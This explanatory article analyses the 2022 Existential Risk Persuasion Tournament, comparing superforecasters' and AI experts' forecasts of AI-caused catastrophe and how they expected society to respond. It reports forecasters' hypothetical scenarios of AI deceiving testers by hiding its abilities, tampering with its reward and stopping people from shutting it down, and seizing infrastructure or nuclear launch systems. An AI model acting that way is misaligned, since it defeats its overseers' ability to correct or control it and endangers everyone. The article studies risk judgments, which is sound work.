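# Skeptical Superforecasters and Concerned Experts on Society's Response to AI Risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

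## What was the tournament, and how far apart were the two groups on AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. Two groups answered the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. Domain experts were participants FRI chose for their knowledge of a particular risk. FRI wanted forecasts from both groups and wanted to see whether four months of argument would bring them closer together.

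The two groups stayed far apart on AI. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert ended with 3%. They argued about the technology and about whether governments, companies and the public would notice a danger and act in time. How much we can learn from the forecasts about society's response depends on who the forecasters were and how FRI collected their views.

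### Participants and stages

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. FRI's full report breaks the 80 experts down into 32 on AI, 15 generalists on long-run risks, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. FRI's forum post on biological risk, written with Bridget Williams, also gives the correct split, but its post on AI risk, written with Rose Hadshar, swaps the two numbers. Hadshar's table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

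To find experts, FRI wrote to organizations working on existential risk, to university departments and to company laboratories, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Its call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied the subject "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000. Karger recalled in an interview that about 500 people applied (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Two analysts screened the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of experts willing to spend four months on a tournament, and he does not claim that they represent their fields.

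The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put them on teams of only superforecasters or only experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups argued directly. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners.

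The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament for its estimates of biological danger. Every participant had to answer the core questions on catastrophe and extinction, plus a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions.

### The AI forecasts

The AI catastrophe question asked for the probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI ends humanity or cuts the world's population below 5,000. Because both definitions count deaths, a future in which AI systems took permanent control of the world but left most people alive would count as neither, however bad it was. Each question had three deadlines, and the final medians in Hadshar's post were as follows.

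| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about 7.9 times as high. The relative gap was much larger for earlier dates, for which both groups thought the danger was small. For extinction, the experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 37 times for 2050.

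In percentage points, the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk. In ratios, they were about as far apart on nuclear war, where Karger gives median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 0.5% among nuclear experts and 0.07% among superforecasters. He thinks both measures matter. Ratios matter in a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies probability by damage, so a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage. Percentage points matter to someone who wants to keep a risk below 5% and needs to know whether it is above or below that level.

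Participants who gave AI risk a low probability still took it seriously. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The argument changed these numbers very little. In the private first stage, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' median also fell, which alone would have widened the gap slightly. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters (51% against 19%, according to a commenter on the Forecasting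 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Karger also says that the people who stayed hardly changed their minds. If so, part of the fall in the experts' median could reflect who was left.

Extensive discussion during the tournament produced little convergence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement pointed to the format. One doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects, and another never formed a connection with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger concedes some of this and says he would now ask fewer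 questions and give the debates more structure. The format is probably not the full explanation, since FRI's 2023 follow-up, in which a small group spent weeks on AI alone, also produced little convergence.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments normally reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. FRI could still reward accuracy on its short-run questions, so it set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe.

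Such a bonus would not motivate anyone on a question about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted how the superforecasters and the domain experts would each answer. The closer these predictions came to the groups' actual answers, the higher the participants scored, and the money depended on that score. The headline medians come from participants' own forecasts, for which they earned nothing directly.

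The method assumes that predicting a careful group's answer makes a person think carefully about the question too. Karger describes an experiment that gives some evidence for this. His team divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one had to predict what superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. But those questions resolved soon, and nobody knows whether the result carries over to forecasts about the end of the century.

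In the XPT, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts. The experts' figure was lower than the median for all superforecasters, though it came from five people.

The superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were better than the experts at predicting other participants' answers. This is decent evidence that they understood the other participants better, but weak evidence that they were right about AI. Hadshar points out that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and the superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members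 have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their friends think. Projection could add to the effect, because people who assume that others think as they do will predict the superforecasters well only if their own estimates are low. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues report that participants with strong fears about AI overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be.

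### What a team rationale can show

Nearly everything public about the participants' reasons comes from team rationales, in which each team had to summarize its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. FRI's analysts then condensed these across teams into lists of arguments on questions such as whether advanced AI would arrive, how it could kill large numbers of people, and whether humans would hand it power or regulate it well.

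The rationales typically attribute an argument to "some team members" or "forecasters assigning higher probabilities" and seldom give their profession. By the later stages the teams were mixed, so an argument for a low forecast may have come from a superforecaster, from an AI expert who doubted the danger, or from a worried person trying to state the other side fairly. Some experts were skeptical, including two XPT domain experts among the eleven skeptics FRI recruited for its follow-up. The rationales also give little indication of how many people found an argument convincing or whether it changed any forecasts.

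FRI's account of the AI debate adds a second layer of selection. Participants wrote more than five million words, and Karger warns that the account is "filtered through the researchers and the research assistants". He describes broad tendencies, with less concerned participants more confident that people would hold back from using risky systems, but this is his reading of the discussions, not a count. The rationales are good evidence that an argument was in circulation, but they don't reliably show who held it.

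### Expertise against forecasting skill?

Short-run accuracy offers little help in deciding which group to trust on AI, since the two performed about equally overall on the 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, against 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. Commenters in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum discussion of the results, argued that such a sample would lean toward alarm and that a more representative sample of AI researchers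 would give a lower median.

They may well be right about the lower median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because worried people choose to study safety, or because studying safety makes people worried. If the latter, a sample with more uninformed experts would be no improvement. The 42% also covers experts in every field, and the share among the 32 AI experts could be higher or lower.

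Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger adds that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Not all good forecasters give low estimates of AI risk. In September 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, although a takeover would not necessarily kill anyone and the figure assumed no earlier AI catastrophe.

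The other worry is anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the experts' final estimate was close to that, at 3%. A survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament shows how easily such estimates shift. Members of the public first gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. After seeing the probabilities of some rare events, the same people gave 1 in 30 million. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number still on it, which suggests they meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular figure.

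An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected the anchoring effect to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts arrived with settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but as of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not tested it on either group. Anchoring explains the gap between the groups less well, because both saw the same list, and the superforecasters' median was a tenth of the popular 5% from the first stage on. To cause the disagreement, the list would have had to influence experts much more than superforecasters. One commenter suggested that it did, without direct evidence. I would treat anchoring more as a reason to distrust the absolute level of all these figures, including the low ones, than as an explanation of why the groups differed.

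Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war, and neither objection applies to this pattern. Knowledge of AI can hardly explain it. General gloominess among the experts is not enough to explain it either, because the two groups' median estimates of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards such as asteroids were virtually identical, at about 0.004%. Karger suspects the explanation is an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is when something goes wrong, though he admits he cannot distinguish such a belief from plain optimism or pessimism.

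## What did each side say society would do?

XPT participants argued at length about whether people would respond well to a threat from AI. Someone who thinks the world is resilient presumably expects them to. The best public record of the argument is in the footnotes to Hadshar's post, which contain extracts from the rationales of nine teams (336 to 344). Hadshar sorts the extracts into reasons for lower and higher forecasts, and the same team often supplied both. Team 338, for instance, recorded a prediction that a human would always supervise dangerous AI and an argument that armed forces would want to use AI in nuclear decisions.

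### Regulation and the incentives against it

Team 337 reported that its less worried members thought "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk", while its more worried members "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". The second remark is the only evidence Hadshar cites for pessimism about regulation, and it seems to have been written by someone who did not share the view. It is also a stronger claim than is needed to justify higher forecasts. Governments could pass many laws on AI and still fail to reduce the danger, and Hadshar's own summary of the argument makes this weaker claim.

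A member of team 341 had the most concrete idea of how regulation might work. The countries where most researchers on advanced AI want to live could pass laws "chilling their research agenda" and pushing it in safer directions, such as a law against training AIs to "optimize humans". These countries would not have to wait for a worldwide treaty. The writer could "imagine, and hope to see" such a law, but did not predict one.

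The main objection was that rushing is profitable. Members of team 337 worried that people, companies and nations would chase short-term profit at the expense of future generations. A member of team 341 saw significant risk in large corporations developing AI, because their main goal is to make money. The same team noted that "all it takes is one careless actor" to create a disastrous system. How much this matters depends on how many actors could build one. If only a few rich laboratories in a few countries can, laws in those countries cover nearly all the danger, but if hundreds of groups can, even a law that 95% of them obey may achieve very little.

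Governments would also have to care enough to act. Team 337 thought people might discount the threat because it is so strange. One of its forecasters added that even people who believed in it might not make it a priority, since they are preoccupied with personal dangers like car accidents and cancer and have little attention left for one that everyone shares. This explains well why a society might prepare too little, but it explains less well why a society would keep doing too little after an AI system had killed people, because the threat would no longer seem strange. The "if/when" in the skeptical prediction already allows for some delay. Team 337 also recorded a more hopeful view, that laws and technical guardrails would quite likely arrive as AI matured, which would not require an accident first.

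In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the less concerned participants also expected regulation, limits on data or some other obstacle to interrupt the scaling laws, under which models improve regularly as developers train them with more computing power and data. A low forecast of AI progress may therefore already include an expectation that governments will intervene. Karger found the groups fairly close on many measures of progress, but he names regulatory intervention as one of the things on which people "really disagree".

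### Control of weapons and critical systems

Other participants based their arguments less on law than on ordinary caution. A member of team 344 wrote, "I just don't see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous enough." In team 341, members with lower forecasts thought people would recognize the risks of AI and so prevent many of the imagined disasters. They did not expect anyone to give an AI sole discretion over nuclear weapons. Team 338 made a similar argument, that "a human will always be kept in the loop", meaning a person would have to approve whatever the system proposed.

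Team 344 argued that armed forces would hold back from using AI in nuclear warfare because built-in delays make a machine's speed useless, while a machine that misreads its sensors adds a great deal of risk. Team 338 started from the same delays but argued that armed forces would be pushed to bring AI into the decision because they want to decide faster how to respond to a suspected attack. The two teams seem to have had different time spans in mind. A missile takes time to arrive, but officials have only that time to work out whether it is real, and they might well value a few extra minutes.

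Team 338 also thought armed forces might adopt AI in the false belief that it was less likely than a person to launch by mistake. This is a serious problem for the skeptical argument, which relies on people seeing that AI control is dangerous. Officers who think the machine is safer will hand over control out of caution. A member of team 337 thought armed forces were prone to such errors because they were overconfident and often understood new technology poorly. This member was most worried about non-Western forces, which may not have taken films like *Terminator* and *WarGames* to heart, but gave no evidence that Western officers had.

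Withholding "sole discretion" from AI is also a weak safeguard. A system that only interprets radar signals and recommends a response has no discretion, but an official with minutes to decide may have little else to go on. Team 339 expected a similar dependence to develop more slowly in civilian life, as people handed over responsibility "for efficiency and convenience" until AI was making decisions about systems they need to survive. This would not require any single reckless choice. Team 340 pointed out that the danger does not depend on human-level AI, because narrower systems could do harm in war, in work with pathogens, or in energy, food and finance.

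AI might also take control that people never gave it. Team 341 thought a capable AI could manipulate people or hack into the software that runs important infrastructure. The team sketched a scenario in which a military program with lax oversight builds a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The new program hides how good it has become at avoiding detection. It passes a test in which it must take over control systems and launch nuclear weapons, then decides to prove itself in reality and attacks on May 1, using the day's military parades as cover. The scenario requires launch systems that software can reach. Participants with lower forecasts expected people to prevent that, which would take secure systems as well as sensible officers.

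### Fighting a hostile AI

If prevention failed, some participants expected people to fight. Team 336 imagined an AI that had concluded it should kill everyone and was trying to take over chip supply chains, mines and robot factories. Meanwhile, people would try to destroy what it was building. The team said this might involve any or all of the United States, with forces around the world, under the sea and to a limited extent in space, and Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, with their "serious capabilities." Team 342 added that AI could help the defenders, for example by making countermeasures to a bioweapon easier to design. But it conceded that producing vaccines at scale takes time and that anti-drone weapons lag several years behind drones.

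The strongest reply came from an AI expert on team 341, one of the few speakers whose profession is identified in the extracts. The expert considered an AI trained to maximize a reward, a score that designers use to guide its behavior. It might be easier for such an AI to tamper with the score than to earn it as intended. If people noticed, they would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason to stop them first. In this scenario people notice the problem and want to act, and the AI is dangerous because it expects them to.

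In team 336's scenario, the defenders would see the threat build up over a long period. Participants with higher forecasts also doubted this. Some members of team 338 expected advanced AI to invent technologies nobody has yet considered, and team 337 argued that an AI could do major harm by gaining control of supply chains, whose weakness the Covid pandemic had exposed. Participants also disagreed about what would happen if there were many advanced AIs. Skeptical members of team 337 thought some could act as checks on others, while team 342 listed the danger that rival AIs would fight over the future and wipe out humans as a byproduct.

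A commenter on Hadshar's post argued that forecasting extinction by a hostile AI is partly geopolitics, because it requires a struggle that humanity loses, and that people who build software have no special knowledge of geopolitics. Another commenter had argued that geopolitical forecasting works because past events show how often things happen, and that AI has no comparable record. Both could be right. Superforecasters probably know more than software developers do about how states behave under threat, but this helps them only as far as a conflict with an AI would resemble conflicts between states.

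Military resistance also has more bearing on the extinction forecast than on the catastrophe forecast, since humanity could defeat a hostile AI and still lose more than a tenth of its population. The same is true of several teams' argument about remote people. Team 344 counted about two million inhabitants of the Sahara and about ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, and others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt such groups down. If they survived, the world's population would stay above 5,000 however badly governments performed. A forecaster could therefore give a very low probability of extinction without having much confidence in society.

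### Safety research and the speed of progress

Several forecasters on team 339 took the popularity of AI safety as a sign that the field would keep growing and might produce breakthroughs. They added that people tend to "under-forecast 'defense'" when they have no record of similar events. This seems plausible, since one attack is easier to picture than the thousands of small precautions that might stop it. Skeptics on team 337 listed possible precautions, including built-in fail-safes and AIs limited to one function each. Team 337's worry that people discount strange threats is compatible with team 339's point, since forecasters could underrate society's defenses while the public underrates the danger.

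A member of team 344 replied that safety research was not keeping pace with AI's abilities, even if it had sped up in the previous two years. The member cited a 2022 tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where forecasters had predicted too little progress on most measures of AI performance but too much on the only measure with some connection to safety. The member called this an isolated data point, and it is weak evidence of how much effort governments and companies would put into safety once they were frightened.

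The two sides perhaps disagreed most about whether society would have time to respond. Team 336 raised the possibility that developers would make a model four times as large and unexpectedly get human-level AI. Companies and society might not be ready, and if the first attempt to make it safe failed, there might not be many more. Team 338 doubted that people could act quickly enough against an AI that was suddenly out of control, and team 339 thought control unlikely if systems quickly became more powerful than expected. Team 343 cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a precedent for sudden progress, since it could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it.

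The tournament's forecasts of economic growth suggest how differently the two groups saw society's response to AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The groups were much closer on when advanced AI would arrive, with medians of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. Karger thinks the disagreement about growth helps explain the one about risk. Someone can expect AI to become very capable and still think the world will absorb it gradually, under regulation and in a controlled way.

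Slow adoption would give governments more time, but it protects people mainly against AI that needs wide deployment to do harm. Growth figures measure how fast businesses and households adopt AI, while the scenarios that worried team 336 begin inside a laboratory, where a system could become dangerous before most of the economy had adopted it.

### The warning-shot argument

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. The rationales mostly imply this idea without stating it. If regulation will develop when AI becomes a risk, something has to show people that AI is one.

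There is little public evidence that superforecasters expected warning shots to work and that experts did not. The Economist covered the tournament in July 2023 in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, a short summary of the coverage, says the two groups differed in how they saw society's response to AI and the limits of human intelligence in dealing with risks. It does not report which group expected what, and it does not mention warning shots.

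The "early-warning indicators" in *Bringing down the curtain* (2023), the print version of The Economist's article, are shorter-term forecasting questions on matters such as the computing power used in large training runs and the fate of nuclear arms-control treaties. Karger and Tetlock hoped the answers would help show whose predictions to take more seriously. A record-breaking training run might inform a forecaster without alarming anyone else.

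A warning shot can save humanity only if the harm is visible, leaves enough people and institutions to respond, and comes early enough. A commenter on Hadshar's post argued that the date when people lose control of AI may matter more than the date of any catastrophe that follows. If AI systems quietly became impossible to remove ten years before they killed anyone, the first deaths would come too late to serve as a warning.

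People then have to draw the right lesson from an accident. If investigators blame a careless operator, they may recommend better training for operators and no change to the AI. If they identify a general problem, the remedy has to cover every developer who could repeat it, including those in countries that suffered no harm. The skeptical case depends on all this happening reliably, even if slowly or clumsily.

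If a clear warning comes before an AI catastrophe with probability *w*, and people then respond well enough to prevent the catastrophe with probability *r*, a risk that would otherwise be *p* falls to *p*(1 − *wr*). If *w* and *r* are both 80%, the risk falls by 64%, which is less than a threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction requires both to be about 95%. The two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 were about eight times apart. Warning shots alone could produce a gap that large only if skeptics were nearly certain that a warning would come and that people would respond well enough, while concerned participants gave this almost no weight.

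Concerned participants did not have to regard society as helpless. An AI expert at the median of 3% thought there was a 97% chance that AI would not cause extinction this century. Such a person needs some plausible way for society's response to fail even after people have seen harm. Commercial and military rivals might each keep developing AI for fear that the other would. Progress might be so fast that the first unmistakable harm was extinction itself, or an AI might behave well until resistance was futile, as the fictional successor to Stuxnet did in its tests. The argument from rivalry is the hardest to sustain, because the pressure to continue would have to outlast public anger over real deaths, whereas speed or concealment would give the public little to be angry about until it was too late.

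Even a clear near miss with AI might not settle the disagreement. Karger would like to ask both sides whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. He suspects that people who worry about AI are more likely to think it did, though he had not yet tested this. If he is right, skeptics could see a contained AI accident as proof that society copes, while the concerned experts could see it as a lucky escape.

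## How much of the gap comes from different views of society's response?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the gap comes from different views of society's response. During the tournament, FRI did not ask how likely AI was to cause extinction if something else happened first, such as a treaty or a deadly accident. Such conditional forecasts could show how far apart the two groups would be if they agreed about society's response. FRI collected some afterwards, in a closing survey and two smaller studies. These forecasts suggest that society's response is one of several sources of the disagreement, but they do not separate it cleanly from the others.

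### Timelines in the closing survey

The closing survey partly tests a rival explanation, that the experts were more worried only because they expected powerful AI sooner. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that changes the world as profoundly. It also asked them to assume "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

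| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

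Different timelines for AGI seem to explain part of the disagreement but leave much of it unexplained. If they explained all of it, the ratio should have fallen close to 1 when participants assumed a date for AGI. It fell from about 9 to 6, and the gap in percentage points grew from 1.8 to 5. The ratio fell further when participants assumed an economic boom, because the experts were less worried about a boom than about AGI. Perhaps they thought that people who had profited that much from AI must have kept it under some control.

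Even this partial test is unreliable. With only 23 experts, a few different answers could have moved the median. FRI also changed the wording, so the conditional questions covered human extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In the tournament's main results, the median forecasts for extinction from all causes by 2100 were also 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from every field. The AGI assumption may therefore have changed people's forecasts much less than the table suggests.

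### The 2023 follow-up

FRI designed its next study to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people, and the journal *Risk Analysis* also published it in 2025. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found many of them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected them to forecast above 10%.

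Both sides forecast the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The study was partly a response to critics of the XPT. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. This time the median skeptic spent 80 hours on AI alone, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had background reading on the case for concern, and most attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind,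 Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarize that person's views. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

Ignorance of the arguments therefore doesn't explain these 11 people's skepticism well. It could explain some of the skepticism among other superforecasters, because FRI chose these 11 partly for how well they reason. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence moderate and acknowledge that people may need longer to really understand the arguments than to learn to summarize them.

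Six of the concerned experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political reaction to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20%, and the third, who had mostly left regulation out of the original estimate, went from 21% to 18%. These three forecasts fell by a total of 38 percentage points, about three-quarters of the whole group's decline.

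The most direct evidence that views of society affect these forecasts comes from only three people. If two months of news could help to halve one person's estimate, someone who had expected that kind of reaction from society all along could have a much lower estimate from the start, even with the same views about the technology.

### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues name four long-term drivers of the disagreement:

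- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult
- how adequately society will respond

The researchers do not estimate how much each of the four drivers contributes to the gap, and their main discussion focuses on timing and goals. The two groups' final medians differed by a factor of about 167. If the four drivers multiplied together and contributed equally, a 3.6-fold difference on each would produce that gap. For example, one group might put the chance that society's response fails at 20% and the other at 72%.

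The disagreement about timing may partly be a disagreement about how society will respond to AI. The two sides agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the median skeptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Part of this delay may come from people choosing to hold AI back. Skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason, compared with 4% among concerned participants.

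FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 1% among skeptics and 32% among concerned participants, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe. Together, the two sets of forecasts suggest that skeptics expected roughly one in eight such disasters to become existential, while concerned participants expected about five in eight, though these fractions are approximate because the two definitions only partly overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues think skeptics may have expected society to respond successfully even after an extreme catastrophe, or may have thought people in remote areas would be hard to kill. Under either explanation, the groups still disagreed widely about whether billions of people would die.

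The skeptics thought society might eventually fail to cope with AI. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. The concerned participants' median was 40%. For the years before 2100, the skeptics' median was 7.6% and the concerned participants' was 35%. The skeptics' forecasts for this century were low largely because they believed the danger was further off.

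### Laws, treaties and pauses

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, skeptics tended to think that society would respond well if AI showed early signs of harming people. One complained that AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". The study's policy questions show how confident skeptics were in particular measures. Participants estimated the chance that each measure would be adopted by 2030 and the chance of existential catastrophe if it was. From these answers, FRI calculated the implied chance of catastrophe if the measure was not adopted.

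| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law requires testing AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 65% | 15% | 20% | 22.9% |
| AI regulation (one-hour forecast) | 36% | 50% | 18% | 27.8% |
| International safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22.2% |
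| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not average out to the group's overall forecast.

The concerned participants generally expected regulation more than the skeptics did. They gave the higher probability on four of the five questions, and on mandatory testing theirs was eight times as high. They probably expected AI to become alarming sooner, which would give governments a reason to act before 2030. The two sides disagreed more about whether such measures were necessary or sufficient. The median concerned participant expected mandatory testing but was not reassured by it. The median skeptic's forecast stayed between 0.09% and 0.14% however any one of the five questions resolved. An enforced pause would reassure the concerned participants most, but their forecast would still be 9%, 100 times the skeptics'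 0.09%.

Near-term policy therefore explains little of the gap. The quality of a later response could explain more, since skeptics may be relying on what governments would do in 2050 or 2080, once dangerous systems exist. The conditional forecasts also have two weaknesses. First, most participants seem to have considered what else would be true of a world with such a law. A strict law might make people safer, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had frightened governments. Second, people may be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered theirs within weeks in response to early signs of political attention.

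### How much one answer could change

FRI ranked possible cruxes by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and thinks some other event has a 20% chance of happening. The person's forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by likelihood, must equal the original forecast (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%).

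FRI measures the change as a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty in a forecast *p* is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the event has probability *c*, and the forecast becomes *p*₁ when it happens and *p*₀ when it does not, then:

VOI = *H*(*p*) − [*c* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p*₀)]

Dividing this by *H*(*p*) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, about 5% in the example. For the best question FRI found for each participant, the median share was 5.3% among concerned participants and 9.5% among skeptics. Low forecasts leave little room for large expected changes. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%.

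Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would bring opponents closer together. The best question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 5% on average, to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned person becoming less worried if METR found no such abilities.

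That 5% is the expected effect of a single question, mainly about what AI can do and with an answer due by 2030, so it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is about society's response. As the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out when it released the study, people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would reconcile them, because if it existed they would already disagree less. News about policy could even widen the disagreement. Whether governments would adopt Muehlhauser's proposals was among the questions most likely to do this, since concerned participants would worry more if governments failed to adopt them, while skeptics would hardly react.

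### Warning shots and failed responses

A separate FRI project came closest to asking about society directly. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts, about events that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skeptical superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, then gave detailed forecasts on a selection. (One was a forecaster with a comparable record but without the official title.)

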